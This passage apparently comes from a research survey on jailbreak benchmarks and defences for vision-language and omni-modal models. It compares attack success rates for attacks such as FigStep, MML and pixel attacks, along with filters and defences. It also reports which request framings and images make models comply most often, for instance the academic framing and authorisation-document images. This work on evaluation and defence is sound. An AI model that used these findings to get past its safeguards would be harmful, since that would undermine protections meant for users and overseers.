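In the published tables, the only result that can be compared directly between the two benchmarks is for VLGuard against FigStep on LLaVA-1.5. VLGuard reduced the ASR from 50.5 per cent to zero in MMJ-Bench and from 15.5 per cent to zero in OmniSafeBench-MM. The benchmarks used different requests and judges, and the requirement for detail in OmniSafeBench-MM may have excluded many of LLaVA-1.5's answers. The two zeros are good evidence that VLGuard stops FigStep on this model, but they don't show that the benchmarks share a scale, because a defence that stops every attack would score zero on any scale.

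CIDER and JailGuard compare very differently in the two benchmarks. In MMJ-Bench, against four versions of pixel attacks, CIDER left an average ASR of about 5 per cent and JailGuard about 24 per cent. In OmniSafeBench-MM, their averages were almost identical, at 19.5 and 19.6 per cent, but the four attacks in that test did not include the pixel attacks CIDER was designed for. Both results can be right, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge CIDER's strengths or its limits.

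AdaShield makes a wider comparison possible. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, also tests AdaShield against FigStep.

| Source | Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, AdaShield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Mean of six open models | 25.1% | 3.1% | 88% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4o | 9.7% | 1.3% | 87% |
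| *Posterior Reweighting* | Qwen3-VL-2B | 28.0% | 15.0% | 46% |
| *Posterior Reweighting* | Kimi-VL-A3B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 44% |

The first two sources report similar relative reductions, although they tested no models in common. In the third, AdaShield was only about half as effective. The newer models may respond less to a warning in the prompt, or the third team may have used a different version of AdaShield. The undefended rates also differ. Jia and colleagues report an ASR of 39.9 per cent for FigStep on Kimi-VL, more than twice the figure in the table.

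### How later defence papers use the benchmarks

Later defence papers have mostly reused parts of these benchmarks. *SafeSteer* (2026), which adjusts a model's word choices as the model writes, uses MM-SafetyBench without its "Illegal Activity" category and judges the answers with LlamaGuard-3. *JailDAM* (2025), a detector, uses MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) assembles its own set of attacks, but it specifies the attackers' budgets and keeps them the same for every model, so another team could reproduce the conditions.

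No defence paper seems to run all of MMJ-Bench or OmniSafeBench-MM unchanged and report the result. The older test sets are more widely used than the newer toolboxes, perhaps because a folder of images is easier to use than software that runs 13 attacks. Even with the older test sets, leaving out one category or changing the judge makes the results no longer comparable with earlier scores.

### MMJailBench

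MMJailBench takes a different approach. Most jailbreak tests combine a particular request, wording and image, so a high ASR doesn't reveal which of them made the attack succeed. Wang and colleagues varied each part separately:

- 272 harmful intents, such as a particular kind of fraud;
- 6 ways of framing the request, for example as a story or an academic analysis;
- 5 kinds of image, including an official-looking authorisation and a picture of the work involved;
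- 2 ways of giving the instruction, as typed text or as text inside an image.

Every combination appears once, giving 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 cases. The average ASR ranged from 2.17 per cent for GPT-5 to 78.38 per cent for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it scored its own answers. Its scores agreed well with those of human experts overall, but the paper doesn't report this agreement for each model.

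Framing mattered more than the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B complied with 91.4 per cent of requests in the academic framing but only 0.7 per cent when the prompt gave it a system role to play. A defence tested on this model with only the second framing would have almost no successful attacks to prevent. Among the images, authorisation documents had the largest effect, raising the ASR by 13 points over no image. A blank image raised it by only 2.2 points, compared with 17 points in MMJ-Bench. The models, requests and judges all differ, but newer models may be much less vulnerable to blank images.

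This design would suit tests of defences well. A defence that reads text inside images and blocks harmful instructions should lower the ASR for those instructions and leave the ASR for matching typed ones unchanged. If both rates fall, the defence is also doing something else, perhaps making the model more cautious in general. An ordinary collection of jailbreaks can't separate these effects because its image and text attacks usually make different requests.

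However, Wang and colleagues did not test any added defences. They also describe their framings as probes, not a full collection of jailbreaks, so MMJailBench includes few past attacks in their published form. To become backward-compatible, it would need to add more of these attacks and test defences against them.

A version with 1,500 cases, chosen to keep the same mix of factors as the full set, gave nearly the same results. Of 32 comparisons, 30 were within 2 points and the largest difference was 3.5 points. With the smaller version, each defence would need about a tenth as many answers per model, which makes it much more realistic to rerun old defences after every release.

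### Audio, video and agents

Some old attacks can be adapted to new kinds of data with little change. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extends the methods of MM-SafetyBench to audio and video. It presents the same harmful requests in 24 forms, so a team can see whether a defence that works on an image also works on a recording. *SafeBench*, an image-and-text benchmark with a leaderboard, also has an audio extension. Text jailbreaks are usually adapted by converting them to speech. One of the sources in *Omni-UBench* does this and then distorts the recording to strengthen the attack. Small pixel changes, however, have no direct equivalent in sound, so an attacker has to optimise the audio from scratch.

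The Omni-SafetyBench project page gives a formula that combines attack success and refusals, using only the inputs that the model understood:

safety score = (1 − ASR) × (1 + 0.5 × refusal rate) / 1.5

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0 and a refusal rate of 1, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. That is reasonable when every request is harmful, but the score can't be the only measure of a defence.

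*Omni-UBench* shows what can go wrong when a filter is tested mainly on old attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues attached the standard wording from published image jailbreaks to harmless pictures. They also blanked out the content of harmful inputs, so a filter should no longer flag them. The table shows three of the systems they tested, with scores out of 100 in the first two columns.

| System | Detecting jailbreaks | Passing ordinary requests | Harmless pictures with jailbreak wording, wrongly flagged | Blanked image inputs, wrongly flagged |
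|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 95.2 | 96.3 | 84% | 79% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 84.9 | 98.5 | 25% | 0% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 60.6 | 97.0 | 3% | 0% |

MultiGuard looks best on the first two measures, the ones most papers would report. The last two suggest that it often reacts to the form of an input rather than any harm in it. It flagged every FigStep attack, but FigStep always uses similar wording, so a filter can catch it without reading the image.

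On average, the systems detected 42 per cent of harmful inputs that consisted only of video, compared with 86 to 90 per cent of those that consisted only of text, audio or an image. The figure rose to 93 per cent for video with text and audio, probably because the harm could also be detected from the text or audio. These detection rates can't be compared directly with an ASR, because an attack that gets past a filter may still fail on the model behind it.

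For agents, *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) provides public code and data. It covers nine models in five domains and counts outputs that match the attacker's target separately from those the attack disrupted in some other way. It also tests one simple defence, an instruction to put safety first, which lowered the ASR for every model and domain but never to zero. Because this instruction is fixed text, it would make a good reference defence.

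Text inside an image is the old attack most likely to carry over to agents, because an agent that reads screenshots may encounter the same text on a web page. The judge must instead check whether the agent clicked, sent or deleted something. A robot's camera sees an image from changing distances and angles, so a stored pixel pattern would need new tests in those conditions before its failure could count as a success for the defence.

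### The case for starting afresh

Some researchers would prefer new benchmarks to one durable standard. Wang, Tian and colleagues, who developed the SDEval method, argue that fixed safety datasets go out of date as models improve and may leak into training data. *USB*, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues, introduces a new benchmark on the grounds that earlier ones cover a narrow range of risks. The new benchmark covers 61 categories of risk and four combinations of safe and unsafe images and text.

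The results for MML support this view. The attack almost never worked on LLaVA-1.5 but succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, probably because a model has to be fairly capable to decode the message. MML would have appeared harmless on a benchmark built around the models of 2023.

New benchmarks can also rank models in the same order without sharing a scale. OmniSafeBench-MM and MMJailBench both test GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-Plus and GLM-4.1V. MMJailBench ranks them in that order, from safest to least safe. OmniSafeBench-MM has results for all three models under seven attacks, and the order is the same for every attack except MML. Someone who only wants to know which of these models is safest might not need a durable standard.

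But the ranking of defences is much less stable, as CIDER and JailGuard show. Old attacks remain useful. FigStep, from 2023, still succeeded 51 per cent of the time on GLM-4.1V, a 2025 model. Replacing the benchmark each year would also discard results for older defences, which few teams have time to reproduce.

A benchmark could add new cases and still keep its scores comparable across releases. SDEval generates new cases by changing the text and images of existing benchmarks. Maintainers could save each batch as a numbered release and run a few old defences on it to link its scores to earlier ones.

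### The smallest set of additions

OmniSafeBench-MM would need the fewest changes to become backward-compatible, because it already has the attacks and defences. Four additions would be enough:

1. **A frozen release.** The maintainers save the requests, the finished attack inputs, the judge and its prompt under a version number. They also keep every answer.
2. **Three reference defences on three open models.** AdaShield-S is a fixed prompt, so its exact text is easy to keep. For VLGuard, the maintainers can store the retrained models. Llama-Guard-3, which checks answers, has downloadable weights. The three work in different ways.
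3. **Two checks for every result.** One is the ASR with no defence, with a blank cell where too few attacks work. The other is the share of harmless requests that the defence blocks, including some that use the wording of known jailbreaks.
4. **A rule for changes.** Whoever adds an attack runs it on the three reference defences. Whoever changes the data or judge reruns or rescores them and publishes both sets of results.

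Testing three models on 1,500 requests under eight attacks, once with no defence and once with each of the three reference defences, produces 8 × 1,500 × 3 × 4 = 144,000 answers. The MMJailBench experiments collected 261,120, so a research group could manage this. The harmless requests would add to the total, but using a smaller sample, as MMJailBench did, could reduce it.

An adaptive track and hidden attacks would make the benchmark a better test of security, but the scores can be comparable without them. A link to MMJ-Bench would be a more urgent addition. The maintainers could run FigStep on LLaVA-1.5 with the 200 HarmBench requests and score the answers with both benchmarks' judges. That would take a few hundred answers and show how much of the 35-point gap between the two undefended rates comes from the judge.
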